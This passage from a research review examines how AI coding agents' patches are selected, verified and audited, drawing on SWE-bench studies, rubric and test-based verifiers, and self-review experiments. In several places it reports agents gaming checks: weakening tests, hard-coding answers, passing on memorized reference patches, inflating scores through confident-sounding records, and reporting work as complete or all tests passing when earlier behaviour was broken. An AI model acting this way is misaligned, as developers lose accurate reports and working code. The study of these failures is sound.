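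A developer who uses this verifier is again partly trusting the agent that wrote the patch, which a clean rerun is meant to avoid. Some of that trust may be justified, because the record also contains command output and test results, and part of the 5.2-point drop may come from losing that evidence. But an agent could also raise its score by sounding more confident, without writing better patches.

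A later verifier also reads the full record, and it chose better than earlier selectors did from the same attempts. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained it on about 100,000 attempts. They compared it with earlier selectors from three systems, Agentless, SWE-Gym and DeepSWE, on 32 attempts per task by two coding models:

| Selector | Runs tests? | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
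|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | no | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | yes | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym verifier | no | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, test-based | yes | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, execution-free | no | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | no | 62.0% | 74.6% |

On Qwen3-Coder-Max, three of the four older selectors did slightly worse than a single attempt, even with 32 patches to choose from. No other agent in this section's experiments solved a larger share of tasks in one attempt than Qwen3-Coder-Max. A stronger agent would leave a selector less room for improvement, and its mistakes may be harder to detect, as Iyengar found on short programming exercises. Selectors that helped weaker agents may therefore help stronger ones less, or not at all.

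SWE-RM's lead does not show that reading records is generally better than running tests, because the test-based selectors in the table depend on generated tests, which have the weaknesses already described. SWE-RM's lead over the other execution-free verifiers is partly due to how much text each can read. When Shum and colleagues limited a version of SWE-RM to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), it could score only 12.5% of the attempts and solved 67.4% of tasks. With 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt and solved 74.4%. The SWE-Gym verifier is limited to 32,000 tokens and DeepSWE's to 76,000.

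The amount of training data also mattered. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes did worse as the pool grew. Shum and colleagues explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar attempt, and that one wrong attempt with too high a score is enough to lead to the wrong choice. This resembles the effect of extreme scores that Yano and colleagues described.

A verifier can be good at picking the best patch and still be a poor guide to whether that patch is good enough to submit. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One was about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores matched actual success rates more closely. With a poorly calibrated verifier, a score of 0.9 might correspond to a 60% chance of success. Calibration matters for a new bug because all the candidates may be wrong, and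 the developer may do better to submit none.

### Checklists, classifiers and generated tests

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, compared several kinds of selector on the same patches. Because of R2E-Gym's results, they hid the agent's record from all of them. Two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, each wrote 16 patches per task, and five selectors chose among them:

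- **Self-consistency** picks the patch whose text is most similar to the others.
- **A patch classifier** has GPT-5 read the task and the patch and estimate whether the patch is correct.
- **Generated tests** come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which explores the codebase before writing them. The selector runs them on each patch.
- **Patch similarity** has Claude Sonnet 4.5 write its own fix. GPT-5 then rates how close each candidate comes to it.
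- **A rubric** is a checklist that Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes after exploring the codebase. GPT-5 marks each item as met or not met.

Each rubric item has a weight from one to three, and a patch's score is the weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight. Some items check whether the changes are small and in the right place, whether they do what the issue asks, and whether the code should run as intended. Others check for cheating, such as weakening the project's tests. Items can be very specific, and one required the patch to add a method called `visit_Compare` to a particular class.

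| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Share of gap | Qwen3-Coder | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Self-consistency | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Patch similarity | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Patch classifier | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

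The rubric scores about four percentage points higher than the patch classifier for both models. Raghavendra and colleagues report the rubric's 54.2% with a margin of about 2.2 points either way, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

Generated tests did barely better than self-consistency, which only compares the text of the patches. But the comparison put the tests at a disadvantage, because the selector used them without the regression tests that had helped a lot in R2E-Gym, and every patch for a task scored zero if the test writer failed to produce a usable file. Combining the tests with the rubric worked better than using either alone.

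The rubric was also the cheapest of the three methods that explore the codebase. Preparing it and scoring 16 patches cost about $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for tests and $0.74 for patch similarity. When Claude wrote rubrics from the task description alone, without exploring the codebase, the score fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder.

Much of the rubric's success came from having a stronger model write it. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics for its own patches, the score was about 45%, which closed only a fifth of the gap. A developer with access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 could instead ask it for a patch. The patch-similarity method starts by doing this, but the comparison doesn't include submitting that patch directly.

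For 100 tasks, the researchers had GPT-5 review the cases in which a patch passed the official tests but had a rubric score below 0.7. GPT-5 judged 54% of these low scores useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It judged the other 46% flawed, for example because the rubric required one particular way of writing the fix. GPT-5 had also graded the patches against the rubrics, so this was not an independent review. The human developers' fixes scored an average of 82% on Claude's rubrics and tended to lose points for making changes in places other than those given in the rubric.

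### Predicting test results instead of running the tests

Running tests requires a working environment for each project, which can be difficult to build. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained a language model to predict the results instead. For each patch, the model writes a test report and a verdict of pass or fail. The selector gets three predictions per patch and picks the patch with the highest average. With eight attempts per task, this raised the score from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier verifiers that also run no code reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts.

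Unlike the other selectors, SWE-World's simulator has the official tests in its prompt, along with the reference patch. The two earlier verifiers had neither, nor would a developer with a new bug, so the lead of almost nine points does not show that simulation is a better way to select patches. Anyone who had the official tests could run them and reach the oracle rate.

The reference patch may also have influenced the candidates themselves. While the agent worked, a second model simulated the output of its commands, and that model's prompt also contained the reference patch. The agent never saw the patch directly, but the simulated output could have given it hints.

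Even with this information, the simulator's prediction matched the real test result only 75.4% of the time. A larger version reached 77.0%. A real rerun is much more reliable where a working environment exists.

### The cost of choosing

Selecting a patch can take more computation than writing the candidates. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LatentSift* for DeepSWE-Preview, an open-weight agent (one whose model anyone can download). Sixteen attempts at a task used about 850,000 tokens, and a hybrid selector similar to R2E-Gym's used another 1,035,000. Most of the selector's tokens went to an execution-free verifier, which read the records of all 16 attempts and discarded half of the patches before any tests ran.

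LatentSift makes this first cut using the agent's hidden states, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads and writes. These already exist when the attempt ends, so no other model has to read the record. The filter compares them with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 unsuccessful attempts on other projects. It scores attempts higher if they resemble the successes, gives later steps more weight, and averages the result with a second score from a small trained model. The remaining eight patches then go through regression tests and generated tests, and the execution-free verifier makes the final choice.

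| Agent | Score with original filter | Score with LatentSift | Reduction in selection tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.3% | 60.1% | 62% |
| R2EGym-32B | 46.6% | 47.7% | 49% |
| CWM | 54.2% | 54.2% | 50% |

One percentage point is only five of the 500 tasks, so the token savings are more convincing than the improvements in score. For R2EGym-32B, using DeepSWE's verifier in the original workflow scored 49.7%, higher than LatentSift, but used about twice as many tokens.

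The first cut, which discards half of the pool, is fairly easy. Han and colleagues looked at tasks for which DeepSWE-Preview had produced at least one correct patch. A correct patch remained for 97.7% of these tasks after a cut by LatentSift, 97.4% after a cut by the original verifier, and 93.2% after a random cut. Keeping the attempts with the fewest steps also worked well. On R2EGym-32B it led to a final score of 47.6%, compared with 47.7% for LatentSift, but on DeepSWE-Preview it was 1.7 points behind.

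LatentSift works only where the developer has access to the agent's hidden states. Its evidence comes from the model that wrote the patch, so it is less independent of that model than a test is. Researchers used test results to label its stored examples, and the training data for the verifiers in R2E-Gym and SWE-RM, as successes or failures. Any patch with hard-coded answers that passed the tests was therefore labelled a success.

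## Audits of patches that passed their tests

The selection experiments counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests. Other researchers have re-examined patches that passed by running more tests, comparing them with the reference patch or judging them by hand. In the two largest audits of SWE-bench Verified, researchers found about 11% and 20% of the accepted patches to be wrong. A wrong patch can pass without the agent cheating, and most of the faults look like ordinary mistakes on inputs that nobody had tested. Researchers have also found patches that solve the task but fail the tests.

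### Program repair before language models

Before language models could write patches, researchers built systems that repaired programs by trial and error. These systems made small changes to a faulty program, such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere, and kept any change that passed the test suite. GenProg, one of the best known, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined its patches and those of two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

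Some of the tests checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, usually zero for success. A program that stopped at once and returned zero would pass such a test, whatever it was supposed to print. Qi and colleagues compared the actual outputs with the expected ones and found that for 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs even on the inputs in the test suite.

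That left 18 bugs with a plausible patch, and GenProg had correctly fixed only two. Of its 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, either by removing a line or block or by returning early from a function. Deleting faulty code stops the fault, and a thin test suite may not cover what else that code did. Some of the patches opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that could only delete functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as good a result as that of any system it imitated.

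The verdicts of "wrong" in this audit are solid because Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in each incorrect patch. They also reran GenProg with those tests added and the scripts corrected. It produced no patches, because the better tests ruled out the wrong ones and GenProg was unable to find correct ones.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured how well patches that passed one test suite did on a second, independent suite. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs from an introductory programming course. The instructor had written the first suite for each program from the assignment's description, and the researchers produced the second mostly by automatic analysis of a correct solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests, and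 the researchers then ran the second suite on those patches. The median patch passed 75% of the tests in the second suite.

The 75% is a share of tests, not of patches, and the second, generated suite had only six to ten tests per program. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. When Smith and colleagues gave the tools only part of the instructor's suite, the patches did worse on the generated suite. When the tools searched with the generated tests instead, the patches did much worse on the instructor's suite. For programs that already passed most of their tests, both tools were more likely to break behaviour than to repair it. The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse.

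In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the correct and wrong patches available to two repair systems, SPR and Prophet. They used 69 bugs from eight open-source projects and varied which kinds of edit the systems could make and in how many places. For 45 of the bugs, no version of the search contained a correct patch. For most of the other 24, the search contained at most one. Patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times as common.

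PHP, whose test suite was about ten times as large as any other project's, was the exception. Its plausible patches outnumbered the correct ones by only tens to one, and for three PHP bugs, every plausible patch was correct.

Wider searches included correct patches for more bugs, but the systems often found correct patches for fewer, because the extra candidates took time to test and more wrong ones passed before the system reached a correct one. Extra attempts by the same agent don't change precision, but a wider search of this kind can lower it because a smaller share of the candidates is correct. Evidence from outside the tests helped. Prophet, for example, first tried candidates that resembled past human fixes. Its standard search contained a correct patch for 19 bugs, and for 15 of them the first patch to pass was correct.

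These ratios don't carry over to current agents, which write correct patches far more often. The older systems also searched for any patch that would pass the tests, while agents on SWE-bench can't see the tests.

### A wrong patch that SWE-bench accepted

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a wrong patch for SymPy, the mathematics library. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it creates them, but users can switch this off. One user reported that, with simplification off, creating the point (1, 2) failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted."

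The error came from a check that raises an error if Python treats the imaginary part of any coordinate as true. With simplification on, SymPy reduces the imaginary part of 1 to 0, which Python treats as false. With simplification off, SymPy leaves it as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejected every point.

The developers changed the condition so that the check raises an error only if SymPy can prove that the imaginary part isn't zero. An agent called CodeStory kept the faulty condition and made the check run only when simplification is on.

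| Point | Simplification | Original code | CodeStory's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | on | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (1, 2) | off | error (the reported bug) | accepts | accepts |
| (*i*, 1) | on | error | error | error |
| (*i*, 1) | off | error | accepts (wrong) | error |

The official tests didn't cover the last row, so both patches passed. CodeStory's patch fixes everything the user complained about, but it also removes a safeguard that had worked in this case by accident. The fault is also hard to see by reading the code. Wang and colleagues had to look up how two other SymPy functions behave before they understood it. A test that creates the point (*i*, 1) with simplification off immediately shows whether a patch has the fault.

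### How many accepted patches are wrong

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all the existing test files, whereas SWE-bench runs only those that the developers changed when they made their fix. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed, excluding tests of coding style and tests that proved flaky over 20 reruns.

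Just running the whole test suite exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. One of them changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes session data, and it failed an existing test of the matching decoder. A developer with a new bug could do the same, since it needs no new tests.

Wang and colleagues next looked for differences between each patch and the reference patch, using a tool they built called PatchDiff. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, and then discards tests with unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

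A difference isn't always an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be correct. Half of the wrong patches damaged existing behaviour, as CodeStory's did, and six fixed only part of the problem. The researchers couldn't judge the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify the behaviour on which the two patches differed.

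If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are certainly wrong. Adding another 23 that only the developers' tests had caught gives 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. The agents' scores were therefore about 6.4 percentage points too high on average.

The sample's margin of error gives a range of roughly 8% to 14%, but the undecided patches add more uncertainty. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. PatchDiff will also have missed some faults, because it used GPT-4o mini, a small model, to write its tests, and because comparing a patch with the reference patch cannot reveal a mistake that both share.

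In an earlier audit, *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) judged patches only by reading them. They compared 251 patches that an agent using GPT-4 had written for the full SWE-bench with the reference patches. Three of the researchers did this independently and then discussed their disagreements. They classed 78 patches (31%) as wrong, incomplete or made in the wrong place. For another 82, the issue or its comments already contained the solution, which makes those tasks a poor measure of the agent's ability but doesn't make the patches wrong.

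Aleithan and colleagues removed both groups and reported that the agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, though the same paper also gives the lower rate as 5.49%. The two figures appear to differ because of 35 patches that the benchmark had listed as successes but whose logs did not confirm that every test passed. The rate is 3.97% without those patches and 5.49% if they are counted as correct.

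Someone who judges a patch by reading it can wrongly reject it as well as wrongly accept it. In one example, the task was to make Django's ordered set reversible. Django stores the set's items as the keys of a dictionary. Aleithan and colleagues call the agent's patch incorrect because it reverses only the dictionary's keys, while the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python produces its keys in reverse order, so on that description the two patches should behave identically, which a test on a three-item set could have checked.

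### Building stronger tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, audited far more patches by automating the audit. They collected 11,041 patches that had passed the official SWE-bench Verified tests, all from the benchmark's 30 highest-ranked agents, and used GPT-5 to write stronger tests for the 500 tasks.

The first of two stages looks for code that the tests never run:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' added tests, and writes new tests.
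2. It rewrites any test that depends on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A program traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them.
4. GPT-5 writes further tests for any of those lines that the tests so far have missed.

A test can run a faulty line and still pass. For example, a test on 4 runs every line of the converting patch for the list function and passes. The second stage therefore starts from wrong patches, called mutants. GPT-5 writes these by altering the reference patch to include subtle faults that still pass the official tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference patch. GPT-5 then adds a test to reject any faulty mutant that passes the new tests, and loosens any test that an equivalent mutant fails.

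The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), including at least one on half of the tasks. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and all 30 agents changed position on the leaderboard. The leader dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place, while the second-place agent dropped from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. Another agent fell from seventh to eighteenth.

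The simplest step, having GPT-5 write tests at the start, had most of the effect, lowering scores by 10.3 points. The search for missed lines increased the total drop to 11.3 points, and the mutants increased it to 14.6. The whole process cost about $1,250. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so a low count of wrong patches can mean that the audit was weak.

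Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of them checked for something specific to the reference patch. In one task, the developers had happened to limit a displayed value to 42 characters, and a new test rejected anything longer. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683 patches, or 15%.

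Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One Django task concerned how the framework passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but the patches from 25 agents do not. Those patches work for text passwords but fail a new test that supplies a number. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong, although their summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Wang and colleagues might have classed such patches as undecided, which would help explain why the two audits' figures differ, at 20% and 11%.

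Yu and colleagues also report scores for 29 models whose agents could use only a command line. Their scores make it possible to estimate how often the official tests accept a wrong patch from each model:

| Model | Passed official tests | Also passed stronger tests | Wrong, as share of accepted patches | Accepted, as share of wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |
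| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |

The last two columns are rough because they count an attempt as correct if it passes the stronger tests and as wrong otherwise. By this measure, between 21% and 34% of accepted patches were wrong across all 29 models. The last column rises steeply, as it did when Iyengar compared models on short exercises. About two in five of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong attempts pass the official tests, compared with about one in forty of Llama 4 Scout's.

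Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the process on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger changes and four programming languages. The best agent on that benchmark had solved only 45.9% of tasks, compared with 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests still caught a wrong patch on 97 of the 150 tasks and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had apparently solved.

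### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove tasks whose tests reject correct patches. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised.

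The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. Both main flaws cause tests to reject correct patches.

One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its class diagrams show the types that programmers have written into their code. The official tests begin by importing `get_annotation`, a function that the developers created as part of their fix and that isn't in the task description. Without a function of that name, the test file fails to load, so a patch can fail even if it draws correct diagrams. In a SymPy task, the developers fixed three issues with one change. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all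 three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model found them difficult. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 left out of the audit may contain more. This selection also makes the audit a poor guide to false acceptances. If a wrong patch can easily satisfy a task's tests, o3 would tend to pass them every time, and the task would never enter the sample.

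OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. By July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* appeared, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review, in which five engineers looked at each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

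The flaws fell mainly into four categories, and three of them work against correct patches:

| Flaw | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Tests demand implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | False rejection |
| The prompt leaves out requirements that the hidden tests enforce | False rejection |
| The prompt points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |
| The tests check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |

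The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' review for 4.1%. Both figures are well below the 97 of 150 tasks on which Yu and colleagues caught a wrong patch, but Yu and colleagues counted a task if even one agent's patch failed a new test. OpenAI's filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, and overly lenient tests produce few of these. Neither of OpenAI's reviews looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed over.

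### Why strict tests can favour luck or memory

Over-specific tests also change which patch a selector picks. Suppose ten attempts at the pylint task produce six correct patches and three wrong ones, none of which uses the name `get_annotation`. The tenth uses the name but mishandles some types in a way the tests don't cover. The selector rejects the first nine and submits the tenth.

An agent can guess the right name, since `get_annotation` is a fairly natural choice. It may also reproduce the name from its training data. SWE-bench draws on public code that many developers use to train their models, so that data may include the reference patch or later versions of the project. Hiding the tests during the task doesn't prevent this.

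OpenAI first noticed this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve as described. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and a decision to add it to the patch. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task. All three could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the reference patch with the correct line numbers.

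A memorized patch may well be correct, but it passes the tests because the model had seen the answer, while the same tests reject equally good patches from models that worked the problem out. This makes the agents with the most exposure to the benchmark look more skilled than they are, and their advantage disappears when a developer has a bug that nobody has fixed before.

With a new bug, over-specific tests can still lead the selector to prefer patches that happen to resemble the test writer's solution. A model that sketches its own solution before writing tests may require the function names it chose, just as one rubric in the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues required a method called `visit_Compare`.

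### Security patches that stop only the known attack

A fix for a security flaw often starts from a proof of concept, an input or short program that demonstrates the attack. Rerunning it on the patched code is an obvious test, but it covers only one route to the flaw. Suppose three functions in a program use the length given in a file without checking it, and a file with a negative length crashes one of them. A patch that adds a check to that function will stop the crash on every rerun, but an attacker can still reach the flaw through the other two.

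1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) measured how often models write incomplete fixes like this. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, the researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex flaws in widely used software, including Linux and Google Chrome. The two models produced 6,080 patches, as noze's *Model-generated patches* reports. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives most of the breakdown:

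| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the application behaves | 20.1% |
| Left at least one existing route of attack open | 49.3% |
| Introduced a new security problem | 2.3% |
| Failed to fix the flaw and opened further routes of attack | 2.2% |

Even the first two rows overstate the success because, according to noze, more than a third of their patches blocked the proof of concept without removing the underlying cause. A verifier that reran only the proof of concept would accept all of these patches, along with any in the third row that closed the demonstrated route but left another open.

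These percentages cover every patch the models wrote, so they don't measure how often a test suite accepts a bad patch. The conditions were also hard, because 1Password gave the models starting information of mixed accuracy, and wrong advice about the fix considerably reduced their success. Six flaws are too few to represent security bugs in general, however many patches the models write for each.

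Security tests can be too strict as well. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) compared five models and later found that five of its tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected ones. Correcting those tests raised the models' success rates by three to seven percentage points but did not change their ranking.

### What human reviewers can add

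People who read a patch can object to things that no test measures, but they can also miss serious faults. In an earlier study that Qi and colleagues discuss, developers answered questions about code patched by GenProg as accurately as they did for human-written fixes, and with less effort. The researchers who ran that study concluded that the patches were easy to maintain. Nothing in the study indicates that any developer noticed the patches were wrong. Most of GenProg's patches simply deleted functionality, and code with less in it is easier to follow. The questions were about understanding the code, and reviewers who aren't asked whether a patch is correct may never check.

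A project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, may turn down a working patch because it is hard to read or does more than the issue requires. Wang and colleagues found a patch for Django that fixed the reported bug but also repeated an unrelated line, so that a list received the same item twice. It passed the official tests, but a maintainer reading the change would have had a good chance of spotting the extra line. Of the 22 patches that the researchers judged certainly wrong, eight were wrong because of additions that were not in the reference patch.

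Researchers or hired engineers judged the patches in the SWE-bench audits described here, and none of the audits asked maintainers whether they would merge them. The audits therefore estimate how many patches are wrong, not how many maintainers would reject. The share rejected could be higher, because maintainers can also turn down correct patches.

Maintainers could also settle many of the cases that Wang and colleagues left undecided. In one, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file. The agent's patch drops the link between a figure and its drawing surface on saving and does not restore it on loading. The reference patch keeps the drawing surface available after loading. Both patches stop the crash, which is the only change requested in the issue. The project's maintainers are in the best position to know whether other code needs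 the drawing surface after loading, and so whether the agent's patch is acceptable.

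## Experiments on tests and reviews produced by AI models

A developer with a new bug usually lacks the official tests and reference patches that the auditors of accepted patches relied on. The developer can instead have the AI agent test its own patch or have a second model review it. How well this works depends largely on whether the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the patch.

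### When a patch and its tests share a mistake

Suppose an agent assumes that the list task concerns only whole numbers, so it writes the converting patch and tests it only on whole numbers. The patch will pass every clean rerun because the rerun repeats the agent's own tests. More tests based on the same assumption would pass too.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) traces a case in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. An agent using GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are labels that programmers attach to a function. Two of them, used alone, registered a command under the function's name. The next request, to make all three work together on one function, came in a new conversation, so the agent had no memory of the earlier work. The agent saw that the latest change had introduced the decorators and concluded, "There was no earlier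 decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote those two so they no longer registered anything when used alone, tested the combined form, which worked, and reported the job complete. Two hidden tests from the earlier request then failed.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of checking confirmatory self-testing. The tests confirm that one chosen solution passes but never check the assumption behind it. Yin and colleagues found it in agents whose job was to write a verifier rather than a patch. For a bug in the chart library Matplotlib, two of these verifiers rejected any patch that touched a folder containing the 3D chart code, although the task allowed such changes. The agents had tried their verifiers only on patches to other folders. Both verifiers rejected all four correct patches in the benchmark.

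### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, BOBA-Bench, measures how often agents miss their own errors and what happens next. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Language models wrote each request's description from tests the developers had added, and the agents never saw those tests. Each request started a new conversation, and the agent worked on the code as the previous request had left it. A separate grader ran the hidden tests after every request, but the agent never learned the result, and the chain continued to the twentieth request whether or not the tests passed. Ten models made eight attempts at each chain.

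A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests that still apply. The models completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. In just under 40% of attempts, every request passed at its own step and nothing broke along the way.

The paper contrasts the 51% with a much higher success rate on single requests, but it gives several such rates:

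| Success rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 95% | Requests taken one at a time (the paper's headline figure) |
| 93–97% | The next request, when it builds on the developers' own code |
| 77–89% | Requests within a chain, up to its first broken test |
| 66–84% | All requests within a chain, with an unrepaired earlier error counting against every later request |

The headline figure is close to the average of the rates in the second row. Those rates probably make the models look slightly better than they are, because they cover only points in a chain where the agent had, with retries, got every earlier request to pass. This restriction excluded 9 to 22 of the 140 projects entirely, depending on the model, and those were probably the harder ones.

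The drop from 95% to 51% does not by itself show that one error causes others. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete all twenty without a failure only 36% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta found that the chance of a first failure stayed roughly constant along the chain, and that this rate accounts for the share of flawless chains. The evidence that errors spread comes from separate comparisons.

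Some of the recorded failures may also be due to faults in the hidden tests. One model labelled the causes of 4,787 failed requests, and a second reran the doubtful cases. The second model attributed 795 failures, about 17% of the total, to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. No human checked these labels. Nearly all the doubtful requests had at least one passing attempt, so their tests could be passed.

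### What the agents' own tests caught

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These figures imply that about 9% of submissions without a passing run failed, so a pass at the end was very weak evidence that the work was correct.

Testing may still have helped while the agents worked. If a test exposed an error and the agent fixed it before submitting, the error was not counted. The remaining errors were mostly ones the agents' tests could not detect, and 59% of them followed a passing run.

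Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 missed errors from earlier runs of five models. In at least 43, the agent's own output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still showed it failing. Rerunning the project's tests might have caught these errors.

In 44% of the first failures in a chain, the agent broke something that had worked, usually something it had built for an earlier request. In 38.5% of first failures, only older behaviour broke and all the tests for the new request passed, so a verifier that ran only those tests would have accepted the work.

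Keeping the tests from earlier requests can therefore help. In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left those tests in the project where the agent could see them. The two models with reliable data both with and without the tests succeeded on the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often when the tests were there. Part of the gain may have come from the names and conventions the tests revealed.

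Outdated tests can also lead an agent to undo correct work. In lkml, a library for reading and writing a data-modelling language, an agent using Claude Fable 5 correctly followed a request to remove the colon between a name and a bracket in the output. Two of the project's visible tests still expected the colon. Two requests later, the agent noticed the failures, put the colon back and reported that all 87 tests passed.

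Four models also wrote full test suites from the description alone. The developers' correct code passed only 30–56% of these suites, depending on the model. The suites caught between 13% and 84% of wrong implementations, but those figures come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

### Asking a second model to review

For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. The reviewers could read the code, write tests and run them before accepting or rejecting an implementation.

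| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% | 1% | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
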